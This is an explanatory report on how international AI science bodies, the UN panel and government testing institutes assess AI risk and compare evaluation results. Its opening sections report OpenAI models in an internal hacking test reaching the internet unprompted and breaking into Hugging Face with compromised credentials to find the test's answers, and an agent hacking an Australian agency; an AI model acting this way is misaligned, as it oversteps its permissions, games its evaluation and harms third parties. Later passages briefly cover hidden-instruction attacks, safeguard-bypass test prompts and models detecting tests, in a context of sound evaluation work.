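# International Scientific Bodies on AI Risk and Whether They Can Replace Binding Authority

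## What shared science and binding authority each mean

Several international bodies now study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). They summarize research, compare tests of AI models, agree on definitions and help make countries' rules compatible. None of them can order a company or a government to do anything. Mostly states have that power, and they use it within their own borders, while AI models cross borders like any other software. People still disagree about whether agreement on the facts can make up for the missing power, and the dispute reached the United Nations (UN) General Assembly in September 2026.

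In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability internally. The models accessed the internet without being told to and used stolen or compromised credentials to break into Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, to look for the test's answers. Two months later, the UN's scientific panel on AI published a report that discussed the breach. The panel's co-chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, said that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together in a real system. In his view, this raised serious questions about how companies train AI agents, which act on their own, the Hindustan Times reported in *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained*.

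Even if every government accepted that account, OpenAI would not have to give the panel its logs or answer its questions, and no international inspector could halt the next test. No global body could fine the company for continuing to train agents in the same way, although the European Union (EU) has its own AI law for companies that sell there. Australia's prime minister announced in September that an OpenAI agent had hacked into an Australian government agency in June, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #82*, but no international body exists to judge such a complaint. The company might still change its methods out of alarm or embarrassment, and national regulators might use the panel's findings under their own laws. The dispute is over how much those reactions can achieve.

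### Shared science

The shared science of AI risk consists of the measurements, methods, definitions and assessments that several governments accept as a common starting point. Acceptance matters as much as accuracy here, because a correct finding may convince only the laboratory that made it. A finding becomes shared when governments that distrust one another are willing to base their arguments on it.

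One product of this work is the assessment, which gathers existing research and states what it shows, how sure the experts are and where they disagree. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the second *International AI Safety Report* at the request of governments at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. It covers general-purpose AI, meaning models that can perform a wide variety of tasks, and makes no policy recommendations. The UN panel's reports are also to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" under its founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025).

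Shared science also produces comparable tests. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, tends to do or can be made to do. Two government institutes can test the same model and get different scores simply because one worked harder at elicitation, which means drawing out the model's best performance. The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists what a network of such institutes has agreed on so far, including that evaluators should specify what a test is for before they design it and describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work.

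Governments also need agreed definitions, or they will use the same word for different things. The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. The treaty does not cover systems outside this definition. Agreed definitions also include risk thresholds, which are the levels of computing power, capability or harm at which extra duties begin.

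Another product is evidence formats that several regulators accept, so that a company doesn't have to redo the same test report or incident record for each country. These formats are the least finished of the four products. When the network's members met in San Diego in 2025, they and the companies present could not agree on how flexible a template for test reports should be.

### Binding authority

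Binding authority is the recognised power to impose obligations, demand information, stop an activity or penalise a breach, whether or not the party concerned agrees at the time. A state may have agreed earlier, when it joined a treaty, but the duty is binding because the state cannot drop it as soon as it becomes inconvenient. Treaties usually allow states to withdraw, but not immediately. A state that renounces the Council of Europe convention, for example, remains bound for at least three months.

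An institution can hold some of these powers and lack others. The power to set obligations would let it require developers to test a model before release. The power to obtain information would let it see the results, including those a developer would rather keep private. With the power to stop an activity, it could halt a training run or the sale of a model already on the market, and with the power to penalise, it could punish anyone who disobeyed. Finally, someone has to settle disputes when two states read the same rule differently.

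International institutions have held all of these powers in other fields. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) describes how the UN Security Council imposed inspections, the destruction of weapons and compensation payments on Iraq. It also cites the European Court of Human Rights, whose judgments bind states.

An authority has legitimacy when those subject to its decisions accept its right to make them. Without legitimacy, it must force through every decision, which is difficult within a state and close to impossible between states. Scientific bodies need legitimacy too. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024) argues that rigour alone does not secure it, and that the existing range of perspectives must have real representation in the work. The paper also acknowledges that involving policymakers in the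 drafting slows the work and can let politics dilute the findings.

Much of AI governance is currently soft law, meaning written commitments, standards or guidance that carry no legal obligation. This includes the safety frameworks in which AI companies describe how they will manage the risks of their most capable models. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. Most risk management was still voluntary when they wrote, though a few jurisdictions had begun to require parts of it by law.

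### The main bodies

The table below lists five bodies that produce shared science or soft law, with one treaty for contrast. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is a group of mostly wealthy countries that decides by consensus. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write technical standards. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation that is separate from the EU and larger.

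| Body | Began | Members | Product | Legal power over AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | November 2023 | Over 100 experts; advisers from 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN | Assessments of general-purpose AI | None |
| UN Panel (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI) | August 2025 | 40 experts serving in a personal capacity for three years | One report a year, plus shorter briefs | None |
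| The Network (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science) | November 2024 | Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US | Shared methods for testing advanced AI | None |
| OECD | 1961 | 38 countries (2024) | AI principles; a reporting framework for AI companies | None; both are voluntary |
| ISO/IEC | IEC 1906, ISO 1947; joint AI committee 2017 | National standards bodies | Technical standards | None, unless a law or contract requires a standard |
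| Council of Europe convention | September 2024 | 21 signatories, of which only the EU has ratified | General duties to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Will bind the parties once in force |

Their memberships only partly overlap. China nominated an adviser to the International AI Safety Report, but it does not belong to the Network and has not signed the convention. The United States belongs to the Network and has signed the convention but not ratified it. Bengio chairs the Report and co-chairs the UN Panel, although the two have different mandates. The UN Panel's remit excludes military AI, and the convention does not cover national defence.

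The convention is also not yet in force. It needs ratification by five signatories, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists one ratification, by the EU on 15 May 2026. The EU is not a member state, so the treaty needs four more ratifications, at least three of them from member states.

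### How binding is an instrument?

Most of these arrangements need a finer description than "binding" or "non-binding". Abbott and colleagues proposed a measure called legalization, which has three dimensions. Obligation is how far a rule legally binds states or other actors. Precision is how unambiguously the rule defines what it requires, permits or forbids. Delegation is how much authority third parties, such as courts or agencies, have to interpret and apply the rule, resolve disputes and possibly make further rules. Each dimension runs from low to high and can vary independently. When ranking whole instruments, Abbott and colleagues give obligation the most weight and precision the least.

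They wrote long before there was an AI treaty, so the placements below come from reading three AI instruments against their indicators.

| Instrument | Obligation | Precision | Delegation | Older instrument with a similar profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention, once in force | High | Low | Low | Vienna Convention on the ozone layer (1985) |
| ISO/IEC technical standard | Low | High | Low | Helsinki Final Act (1975) |
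| OECD AI principles | Low | Low | Low to moderate | OECD guidelines for multinational companies (for obligation) |

The convention scores high on obligation because it is a treaty that states ratify, but its wording weakens that obligation somewhat. For example, each party must take "as appropriate, measures to promote" reliability. The convention scores low on delegation. Parties report on what they have done, first within two years of joining, and a conference of the parties can recommend how to interpret the text. States settle disagreements through negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice. The Council of Europe has a human rights court, but no body has an equivalent role under the AI convention.

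Imprecise rules do less harm when the authority to interpret them is delegated to a body such as a court. The Sherman Act, the basis of American antitrust law, is famously vague, but courts have spent more than a century making it precise. States seldom have such a court to settle questions between them, and Abbott and colleagues observe that the actors governed by a vague rule then usually interpret it themselves. Under the convention, each government will mostly decide for itself what was appropriate.

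An ISO/IEC standard, by contrast, is precise enough for an auditor to check a company against it clause by clause, but the company may ignore it unless a law or a customer requires it. The OECD principles are both general and voluntary, though they involve a little delegation because the OECD tracks how countries put them into practice.

The measure deliberately leaves out whether anyone complies and how strict a rule is. A more precise rule is not always stricter. In an example from Abbott and colleagues, telling drivers who normally go 50 miles per hour to "drive slowly" may bring them down to 40, while a limit of 55 changes nothing. A high score also does not show who has to obey. The convention binds states and affects companies only through national or EU law. The EU has declared that it will apply the convention to private firms through its AI Act.

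A treaty's scope matters just as much. The convention exempts research on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. One of the models in the Hugging Face breach was unreleased and the test was internal, so the convention might not have covered that model even if the United States had ratified it.

Softer forms can still be a reasonable choice. Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, stress that states and firms often prefer them. When states contest a norm or guard their sovereignty closely, a soft instrument may be the only kind they will accept.

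### Substitute, precondition or complement

People who agree that shared science matters can mean different things by that, and notation helps separate their claims. Let V(s, a) be how much danger falls, where s is 1 if governments share the science and 0 otherwise, and a is 1 if some institution has binding authority and 0 otherwise.

Shared science would be a full substitute for authority if V(1, 0) = V(1, 1), meaning that once everyone accepted the facts, binding authority would add nothing. Technical coordination can work this way. Engineers follow a common file format because everyone else does, so nobody has to police them.

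Shared science is a strict precondition if authority achieves nothing until that science exists, that is, if V(0, 1) = V(0, 0). Pouget and colleagues call shared scientific understanding a "necessary precondition" for progress on climate change, biodiversity and radiation. They add that it does not guarantee cooperation, a point readers tend to miss. Even if shared science is a precondition, how much it achieves by itself is a separate question.

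Two things are complements when each makes the other work better. In the notation, V(1, 1) − V(0, 1) is greater than V(1, 0) − V(0, 0), meaning that the same knowledge reduces danger more where someone has the power to act on it. A strict precondition is also a complement, provided authority adds something once the science is there. But a complement need not be a strict precondition, since an authority may work passably with poor evidence and better with good evidence.

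Nobody can measure V, and the relation may differ between tasks. Good evidence may make an order unnecessary when a developer would bear the losses from its own accident, but it may change very little when the developer gains and other people bear the losses.

There are three main positions in the debate. Some think shared science is enough for now, because governments can compare findings and act on them at home. Others think science must come first, because rules written without it will target the wrong things. A third group wants binding authority now, because AI may cause harm before scientists can prove the risk.

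The American position in September 2026 came closest to the view that science is enough. President Trump told the General Assembly that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI, and soon afterwards agreed with China to hold a dialogue about risks and benefits and to set up a channel for communicating about incidents. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had argued in July 2026 that science should come first, saying "The world cannot govern what it cannot understand" as he introduced the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*.

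In the same month as Trump's speech, leaders of more than 20 countries urged binding safety measures, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026). Their proposal was tentative, however. Pajhwok Afghan News's *20 countries call for international body to oversee AI* (2026) reports that they asked for cooperation that would include exploring the creation of a body to set and enforce standards. Two days later, the heads of major AI firms asked the UN to regulate the technology they were building, according to AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026).

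Those who want science first and those who want binding authority now both face what Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma. If governments act early, they may entrench measures that do not work, but if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave society exposed to serious harm. In its preliminary report, the UN Panel similarly concluded that policymakers need evidence to govern AI well, but that by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to use it.

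## How expert panels turn research into a common assessment

The people who write an AI assessment review what other researchers have published and do no experiments for it themselves. They judge which findings hold up and state how confident readers should be in them. Someone must first decide who writes the assessment, what the writers may cite and whether governments may change the text. Those decisions largely determine how soon the assessment appears and who accepts it.

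People who design expert panels usually start from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the UN established in 1988. The IPCC's member governments approve the summary of each report line by line. Governments have less control over the two AI assessments. For the International AI Safety Report, governments nominate advisers, and the writers decide how to use their advice. For the UN Panel, governments appoint the members but have no say over the text.

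### From mandate to finished text

Governments commissioned the Safety Report at Bletchley in 2023, but the United Kingdom alone set the procedure and gave the chair full editorial control, as Pouget and colleagues noted. The UN Panel took more negotiation. The UN's *AI Panel and Dialogue* timeline shows that consultations ran from January 2025 and that member states were on their fifth reading of a first draft by mid-May. The General Assembly adopted the final mandate by consensus that August, as Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reported in *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

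Three UN bodies reviewed more than 2,600 candidates for the UN panel's 40 seats (AP, 2026), and the Secretary-General proposed a list to the General Assembly. The Assembly's rules allow no more than two members of the same nationality or affiliation, exclude UN employees, and require all members to disclose conflicts of interest throughout their service. The IPCC also chooses from nominations. According to *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025), governments and organisations nominate candidates, and a bureau of experts picks authors for their expertise and for a balance of regions, genders, institutions and disciplines.

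The IPCC's authors rely on peer-reviewed literature. That works badly for AI, because researchers often publish important results without waiting for peer review. The Safety Report's writers therefore use their own judgement. Bommasani lists their criteria as originality, impact, and transparency about methods, prior work, limitations and opposing views. The UN Panel is limited to synthesising and analysing existing research, but its references include safety frameworks and technical posts that AI companies published.

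Each body also needs a way to handle disagreement. IPCC authors debate until they agree, without voting. When they remain unsure, they use fixed terms tied to numerical ranges, so that "likely" means a probability of at least 66%. They can also describe rival interpretations. Advisers to the Safety Report can ask for a dissent to be printed. Ireland's representative did so in the 2024 interim version, objecting that its general tone was "excessively negative".

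The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI split into seven working groups, on subjects from AI science to child safety. Bengio described the process to the General Assembly at the UN's *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026). Any member could read another group's drafts and attend its meetings, and volunteers from each group formed an editorial team for urgent decisions. The result represents a "broad consensus", and the Panel does not expect every member to endorse every point.

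The procedures differ most in who approves the text. Outside specialists check early drafts of the Safety Report. The government nominees and a group of senior researchers then comment on a full draft, as do civil society organisations and companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The writers incorporate comments "where appropriate", in the words of Bengio and colleagues, and the chair takes final responsibility. The UN Panel approves its own report. In the IPCC, scientists write the long underlying report, but representatives of 195 governments must agree on the summary that most policymakers read.

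| | International AI Safety Report | UN Panel | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role of governments | Nominate advisers | Appoint the members | Nominate authors and approve the summary |
| Sources | Published work that the writers judge to be of high quality | Existing research | Mainly peer-reviewed literature |
| Final say on the text | Chair and writing team | The 40 members | Governments, for the summary |
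| Time per report | About a year | A year; under five months for the first | Five to seven years |
| Main audience | AI summits | Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Governments and climate negotiators |

The Global Dialogue, which the Assembly created alongside the Panel, meets for up to two days a year and ends with a summary by its co-chairs. In 2026 the Panel published its report on 1 July and the Dialogue opened in Geneva on 6 July, so delegates had less than a week to read the report.

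### Speed, rigour and acceptance

In 2003 David Cash and colleagues, who studied how science informs environmental decisions, argued that an assessment has influence when its audience finds it credible, salient and legitimate. A credible assessment is scientifically sound, a salient one is relevant to a decision its audience faces, and a legitimate one comes from a process that treated different interests and values fairly. Improving one of these qualities can damage another. For example, wide consultation can make a report more legitimate but delay it until it is no longer relevant.

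The IPCC gives up a great deal of speed for legitimacy. A government that has approved a sentence will find it awkward to dismiss later, and Pouget and colleagues think this is why countries build IPCC findings directly into their policies. Critics have accused the IPCC of making overly optimistic predictions for the sake of political compromise.

The International AI Safety Report comes out quickly, with full editions in January 2025 and February 2026 and two shorter updates in between. No government could remove a finding. But only a few dozen countries, most of them wealthy, took part in the early process, so other states can easily treat the report as the opinion of those countries.

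Pouget and colleagues recommended two separate assessments in 2024. The UN would run a slow, broad process like the IPCC's, with governments helping to write the report, while a separate group of scientists would assess the most advanced AI every year. They warned against a UN panel controlled only by scientists, which they thought might dilute the findings on risk and still lack the acceptance that comes from involving governments.

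*AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) suggested a design that the UN did not adopt, in which a council of 40 states would approve each report. The council could change the scientists' wording only by a two-thirds majority, and any state that lost the vote could add a dissenting footnote. A single government could therefore record an objection but could not block the report, whereas it can block one under the IPCC's consensus rule.

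At the launch of the Panel's report, Bengio explained why the members preferred to separate science from policy. According to a UN transcript, he said that truth and preferences are different things and that "when they mix, the truth gets distorted". People who had watched governments argue over the IPCC's summaries had advised the Panel to keep policy out.

Even with governments kept out, the Panel faced pressure towards caution. Its other co-chair, the journalist Maria Ressa, told the General Assembly that 40 scientists who must agree will "build toward the center". She called the report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". The most contested findings needed the most evidence and negotiation.

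That filter also applies to good news. For instance, the Panel did not endorse the claim that AI will raise productivity across whole economies. Its report still contains a strong warning that the gap between AI's capabilities and the methods for managing its risks may lead to catastrophic outcomes. However, readers can't easily tell what the negotiations removed. The British representative anticipated this problem at the meeting where the Assembly appointed the members, and urged them to publish rules for how they would use evidence and manage differences of opinion (UN, 2026).

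The two AI assessments are also not fully independent of each other, despite their separate mandates. Besides Bengio, at least two members of the UN Panel, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers to the Safety Report, and the Panel cites that report repeatedly. Sharing experts saves effort, but it makes agreement between the two bodies weaker confirmation than agreement between wholly separate teams.

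### What the 2026 editions found about the evidence

Both assessments describe strong evidence about what AI models can do and much weaker evidence about what happens when people use them. Bengio and colleagues found many documented cases of AI being used for scams, fraud, blackmail and non-consensual intimate imagery, but little systematic data on how common or severe such cases are. They also considered a plateau, steady improvement and dramatic acceleration in AI progress all plausible up to 2030.

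The UN Panel listed seven areas in which it could not yet draw confident conclusions, two of which concern the economy. AI speeds up many individual tasks, but economists do not know whether those gains will add up to faster growth. The evidence on jobs is mixed. One study found that employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 fell by roughly 15%, in relative terms, in occupations exposed to AI, while Danish data showed almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The Panel suggests that the same technology may have different effects under different institutions.

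Two other gaps concern the physical side of AI. Companies and governments have no standard way to measure AI's energy use, water use and emissions from start to finish. Researchers also know little about the full effects of its supply chain, from mining to discarded hardware.

The Panel found that AI is gradually lowering the expertise a person needs to develop dangerous biological agents. The size of this risk, and the conditions under which it could lead to a deliberate pandemic, remain poorly understood. The Panel also cannot examine the risk in military programmes, because its mandate excludes them.

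The sixth gap is about AI's effects on people's autonomy and society. Researchers have case studies and usage figures, but these are snapshots, and nobody has traced how individual conversations with AI add up to changes in public life.

The Panel inventoried the instruments that companies, countries and international bodies use to govern AI, which Ressa numbered at over 40. It found only thin evidence on whether they work. This is the gap that matters most for the choice between shared science and binding authority. Neither supporters of binding rules nor supporters of voluntary ones can point to a strong record for AI.

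The existing research also comes mostly from rich, English-speaking settings, and economists have mainly studied large firms and formal jobs. A panel with members from 37 countries can point out these gaps, but it can't fill them by summarising existing studies.

### The evidence dilemma

A government facing the evidence dilemma must choose between acting early and waiting for better evidence. A simple calculation shows what it needs to know. Suppose a measure costs C. Let p be the probability that the risk is real, L the harm if it is, and e the chance that the measure would prevent that harm. Acting now is worthwhile if

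p × e × L > C.

If the harm would be ten times the cost of the measure and the measure is sure to work, the government should act once it thinks the harm is more than 10% likely. If the measure has only an even chance of working, the threshold rises to 20%. Both thresholds are far below proof, so when the harm is severe enough, waiting for conclusive evidence is a mistake even if that evidence later shows there was no danger.

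A panel can therefore help a great deal without settling a question, as long as it gives usable estimates of p and e. But if most members put a risk at one in five and a few put it near zero, a consensus text may omit the number. The IPCC addresses this problem with fixed terms for likelihood. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues instead added scenarios and forecasts from the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies prediction.

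Speeding up the panel would have limited benefit, because most of the delay comes from the underlying research. Ressa said the members wrote their report in about a month and a half, using figures that ran to May. But studies of AI's effect on jobs take one or two years, according to Bengio, and by then people are using more capable models.

The Panel cites research in which the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, task length would grow by 16% to 30% during the six weeks a panel spends writing, and between 3-fold and 64-fold during a study that takes one to two years. Over a five-year IPCC cycle, it would grow about 380-fold even at the slower rate. The trend may not last, and longer tasks do not necessarily mean proportionally greater danger. But the comparison suggests that giving up the IPCC's timetable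 made assessments much more current, while cutting the writing from six weeks to three would help very little.

Publishing quickly helps more when the evidence is a single event than when effects build up slowly, as with changes in employment or in children's attachment to chatbots. The Panel had already released its July report when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face later that month, and by September it had published a discussion of the breach.

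The Panel called the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable". Its suggestions include harder tests, incident reporting and continuous monitoring after release. These would produce evidence sooner, but people outside the Panel would have to do the work, and AI companies own much of the data.

Bengio advised governments to choose policies that would work whether AI stalls, improves steadily or accelerates. Ressa added that mistakes with AI may be irreversible, which would increase L in the calculation above and so lower the threshold for acting. A panel can explain this, but governments have to decide what to risk.

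### Agreement on what to study

Scientists have found it easier to agree on research priorities than on the size of the risks. A meeting that Singapore hosted in May 2026 led to the second Singapore Consensus on AI safety research (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance, along with government institutes and universities.

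Rivals can agree on this because they give up little by doing so. A company that learns how to stop an AI agent from following hidden instructions on a web page loses nothing if its competitors learn it too. The contributors say research on managing risk is often an "area of mutual interest", at least when it doesn't involve sensitive intellectual property. Their first edition, in 2025, covered how to assess risk, how to build trustworthy systems and how to control them after release. In 2026 they added society's resilience to failures and misuse, because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough.

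The document also argues against relying on research alone. It states that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that better methods are not enough without stronger incentives and accountability for developers who fail to adopt good practice.

Their clearest example is AI-generated sexual abuse imagery of children. Developers can already filter such material out of training data, and tools exist to detect it in model outputs. The contributors call this science comparatively mature and say that progress is mainly limited by a lack of standardisation, adoption and safeguards that users cannot easily remove. But they list many unsolved problems for the risk of AI agents escaping human control, such as how to test a model that can detect that it is being tested.

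The value of more shared science varies by risk, even in the judgement of people who do the research. For abuse imagery, they already know what would help, but not every developer has a reason to do it. National law, liability or pressure from customers might provide that reason without an international order. Still, this is evidence against the view that agreement on the facts makes authority unnecessary, and it comes from a group that includes the companies' staff.

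### When a government withdraws

The US Department of Commerce was named on the first Safety Report in 2025. American officials commented on drafts of the second, but Bengio confirmed that they declined to sign the final version. The United States is not on the published list of countries that nominated advisers. It is unclear whether the officials objected to the content or were pulling back from international agreements. The United States had left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization the month before.

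The refusal did little damage to the science. Researchers at Stanford, Harvard, Princeton and other American universities helped write the report, and American companies reviewed it. But the report lost the acceptance of the government with the most power over the leading AI companies.

On 12 February 2026, the United States forced a recorded vote on the UN Panel's members, although the Panel's mandate had passed by consensus six months earlier. The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with Paraguay joining the United States in opposition and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did China and Russia. Ukraine objected to the Russian member, who it said had ties to a state-owned bank.

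The American representative, Lauren Lovelace, called the Panel an overreach by the UN and criticised the selection of its members as non-transparent, AP reported. She said the US would "not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian regimes might influence. The Panel has no authority over AI, and its mandate does not allow it to recommend policies. Ressa has argued that this restraint makes its report usable in Washington, Beijing and Manila. The restraint did not win the Panel acceptance in Washington, although two Americans serve on it.

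Support for the Panel has since become tied to other disputes. In November 2026 a UN committee voted 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions, for a Russian draft resolution that backed the Panel and the Global Dialogue, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The EU, which had welcomed the Panel in February, objected that the draft tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, said its concerns were mainly procedural. Those objections were not a rejection of the Panel's findings. The full Assembly was due to vote on the draft in December, as 72news.ru reported in *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026).

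The Panel has some reason to worry about such quarrels. The Assembly gave it staff support only "within existing resources", and the Panel has depended on contributions from Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund. Bengio has asked governments to pay for more in-person meetings. The Assembly may also reconsider the Panel's mandate in the session that begins in September 2027.

### Do assessments change policy?

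The IPCC has the longest record, but its influence is hard to measure. Bommasani credits it with broad changes in international practice and notes that its six reports have been closely tied to major climate agreements, including the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement. The timing is consistent with that influence but does not show that the reports caused the agreements. The IPCC's original task included suggesting elements for "a possible future international convention on climate", so governments were already thinking about a treaty before the first report. The same concern about climate may have led to both the reports and the agreements.

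At the launch of the UN Panel's report, a journalist from the news agency AFP challenged the co-chairs, saying that the IPCC had spent decades explaining the science and "it didn't work". Bengio replied that governments could look for common policies in the Global Dialogue and that scientists were free to campaign as individuals.

To judge the IPCC's influence, one would need to know what governments would have done without it, which neither the journalist nor Bommasani could say. Emissions alone cannot settle the question, since a report may change what governments agree to without changing how far they carry it out. It is easier to see that the IPCC's procedure leaves governments less room to dispute the basic facts in climate negotiations, because they have already approved the summary. No government has approved the text of either AI assessment.

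## How government institutes make test results comparable

Expert panels rely on tests run by others, but two careful teams can test the same AI model and report different abilities. Government testing institutes have begun to agree on methods through a network originally called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members have run three joint exercises and completed their first guidance document in July 2026.

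### The three joint exercises

The members used the exercises to study testing methods and did not present the scores as judgments of the models. The members' roles in the table below come from *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), which drew them from the published reports.

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama-3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B) | Two models as office agents and two as hacking agents, names withheld |
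| Languages | 14 in one of three tests | 10 | 9 for fraud and data leaks |
| Tasks | School maths, reading comprehension, multilingual questions | 699 prompts on crime, privacy, intellectual property and attempts to bypass safeguards; two sets of hacking tests | 156 tasks per language on fraud and data leaks; 119 hacking challenges |
| Leaders, who also ran models | US, UK, Singapore | Singapore, Japan, UK | Singapore, UK |
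| Others who ran models | None recorded | Australia | Australia, France, South Korea, EU |
| Data or analysis only | Not recorded | Canada, France, Kenya, South Korea, EU, US | Canada, Japan, Kenya |
| What differed between sites | Prompts, answer lengths, scoring code | Computing set-up, for repeats in Japanese and Mandarin | Randomness, prompts, tools and limits, all varied on purpose |

Singapore and the UK ran models in all three exercises, while Adan and colleagues found no record of Canada or Kenya running a model in any of them. Kenya first marked answers in Kiswahili and later wrote ten new tasks on fraud and phishing, which Singapore ran on its own platform. There is no record of the United States taking part in July 2025, although the British-led team used the American institute's version of a hacking test. The Network had not published a fourth exercise by October 2026.

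When one institute runs most of the tests, the results are consistent but provide weaker confirmation, because an error in Singapore's software could affect the results in every language. The published reports may understate what the other members did. Canada's role was similar to Kenya's, so national wealth alone does not explain who ran the models.

### Why competent institutes get different scores

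In November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes gave Llama-3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, the same set of primary-school maths problems. All three showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The UK reported 94.8% correct and the US 96.4%, but Singapore initially got 89.9%, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*. The teams shared their code, read the transcripts together, and found that their programs differed in how they extracted the final answer from the model's text and in how much text they let it write. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

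In the same exercise, the teams deliberately prompted the model differently on a reading test that includes unanswerable questions. The US team let it reason before answering and spent time refining detailed instructions. The model scored 82.7 out of 100 for the US team, 77.5 for Singapore and 73.3 for the UK, which gave basic instructions and no examples. None of these scores is wrong. The US score is closer to what a skilled user could get from the model, and the UK score may better reflect casual use.

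The choice of questions can matter even more. In July 2025, teams from the UK, the EU and Australia tested two models on Intercode and Cybench, two collections of hacking puzzles in which an agent must find a hidden string of text. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that, with the standard prompt, one model solved 67.5% of the Intercode puzzles and 10.5% of the Cybench puzzles. An institute that used only Intercode would give a government a very different picture of that model's hacking ability than an institute that used only Cybench.

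Scores also depend on how testers count repeated attempts. Each model tried every Intercode puzzle ten times and had both successes and failures on about half of them (39 of 79 for one model and 45 for the other). Suppose a model solves a puzzle one time in five. An institute that averages over attempts would score it at 20%, while one that counts any success in ten tries has an 89% chance of marking the puzzle as solved.

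Some other differences mattered less than the teams expected. When they removed one of an agent's programming tools, the agent usually managed without it, for example by running Python from the command line. Increasing the randomness of word choice lowered one model's success rate but barely affected the other's, possibly because the second model ran with extra settings that already limited randomness.

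Graders also disagree about which answers are acceptable. In February 2025, Singapore had a separate AI model judge each answer, and speakers of each language then checked its decisions. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI judge and the human reviewers disagreed on 18.9% of answers in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu. They disagreed most often over answers that opened with a warning and then gave harmful information. In one prompt, a user had a lock of a named man's hair and wanted to run a DNA test on it. The tested model explained what the test would need and suggested consulting a lawyer. The AI judge accepted this answer, but the human reviewer did not.

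Agents were harder to judge. In July 2025, AI judges and people disagreed on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the judge and the language, and the AI judges were usually more lenient. Adan and colleagues point out that disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, whose speakers have the least control over the grading tools. The February figures do not fit that pattern, because Japanese had the highest disagreement rate although Japan helped lead the exercise, and the rate for Kiswahili was no more than 5%.

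Translation can also change what a question tests. Canadian reviewers of the Cantonese answers noticed that a prompt about copyright infringement involved T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The poem has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016, so a model that helped with the request was not assisting infringement there.

### From the purpose of a test to its report

In its July 2026 *Best Practice* document, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science sets out how evaluators should make and record these choices. The document is for outside evaluators who use existing tests with automatic marking, and it builds on draft guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses the American institute.

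Evaluators start by defining the objective of the test, which they should also state in their report. Someone choosing between models for office work needs different tests from someone assessing whether a model could help criminals break into computers.

They then define the construct, the specific ability they want to measure, such as answering graduate-level science questions. The definition should state what it excludes, and evaluators should measure distinct skills separately. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure, and a test can lack it even when the scoring is accurate. In July 2025, for example, agents were less likely to carry out malicious instructions hidden in their material when they worked in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team suspected that the models were simply worse at following instructions in Farsi, which would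 mean the test was measuring incompetence as well as safety. The team expected the models to become less safe as their Farsi improved.

The next step is to survey the available tests. Evaluators should read sample questions, check that the difficulty suits the models and consider whether developers may have trained on the answers. Comparing the model's score with people's scores also helps, since 10% might be a strong result on a very hard test. The Network warns that automatic marking can bias the choice of tests towards abilities that a machine can score easily.

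The protocol fixes how evaluators will prompt the model and score its answers. The Network recommends scoring every model the same way, but it allows more freedom in the prompts. An evaluator who wants to know how a particular prompt performs should use it for every model. If the aim is to find out what each model can do, identical prompts may be unfair, because one model may misinterpret instructions that suit another.

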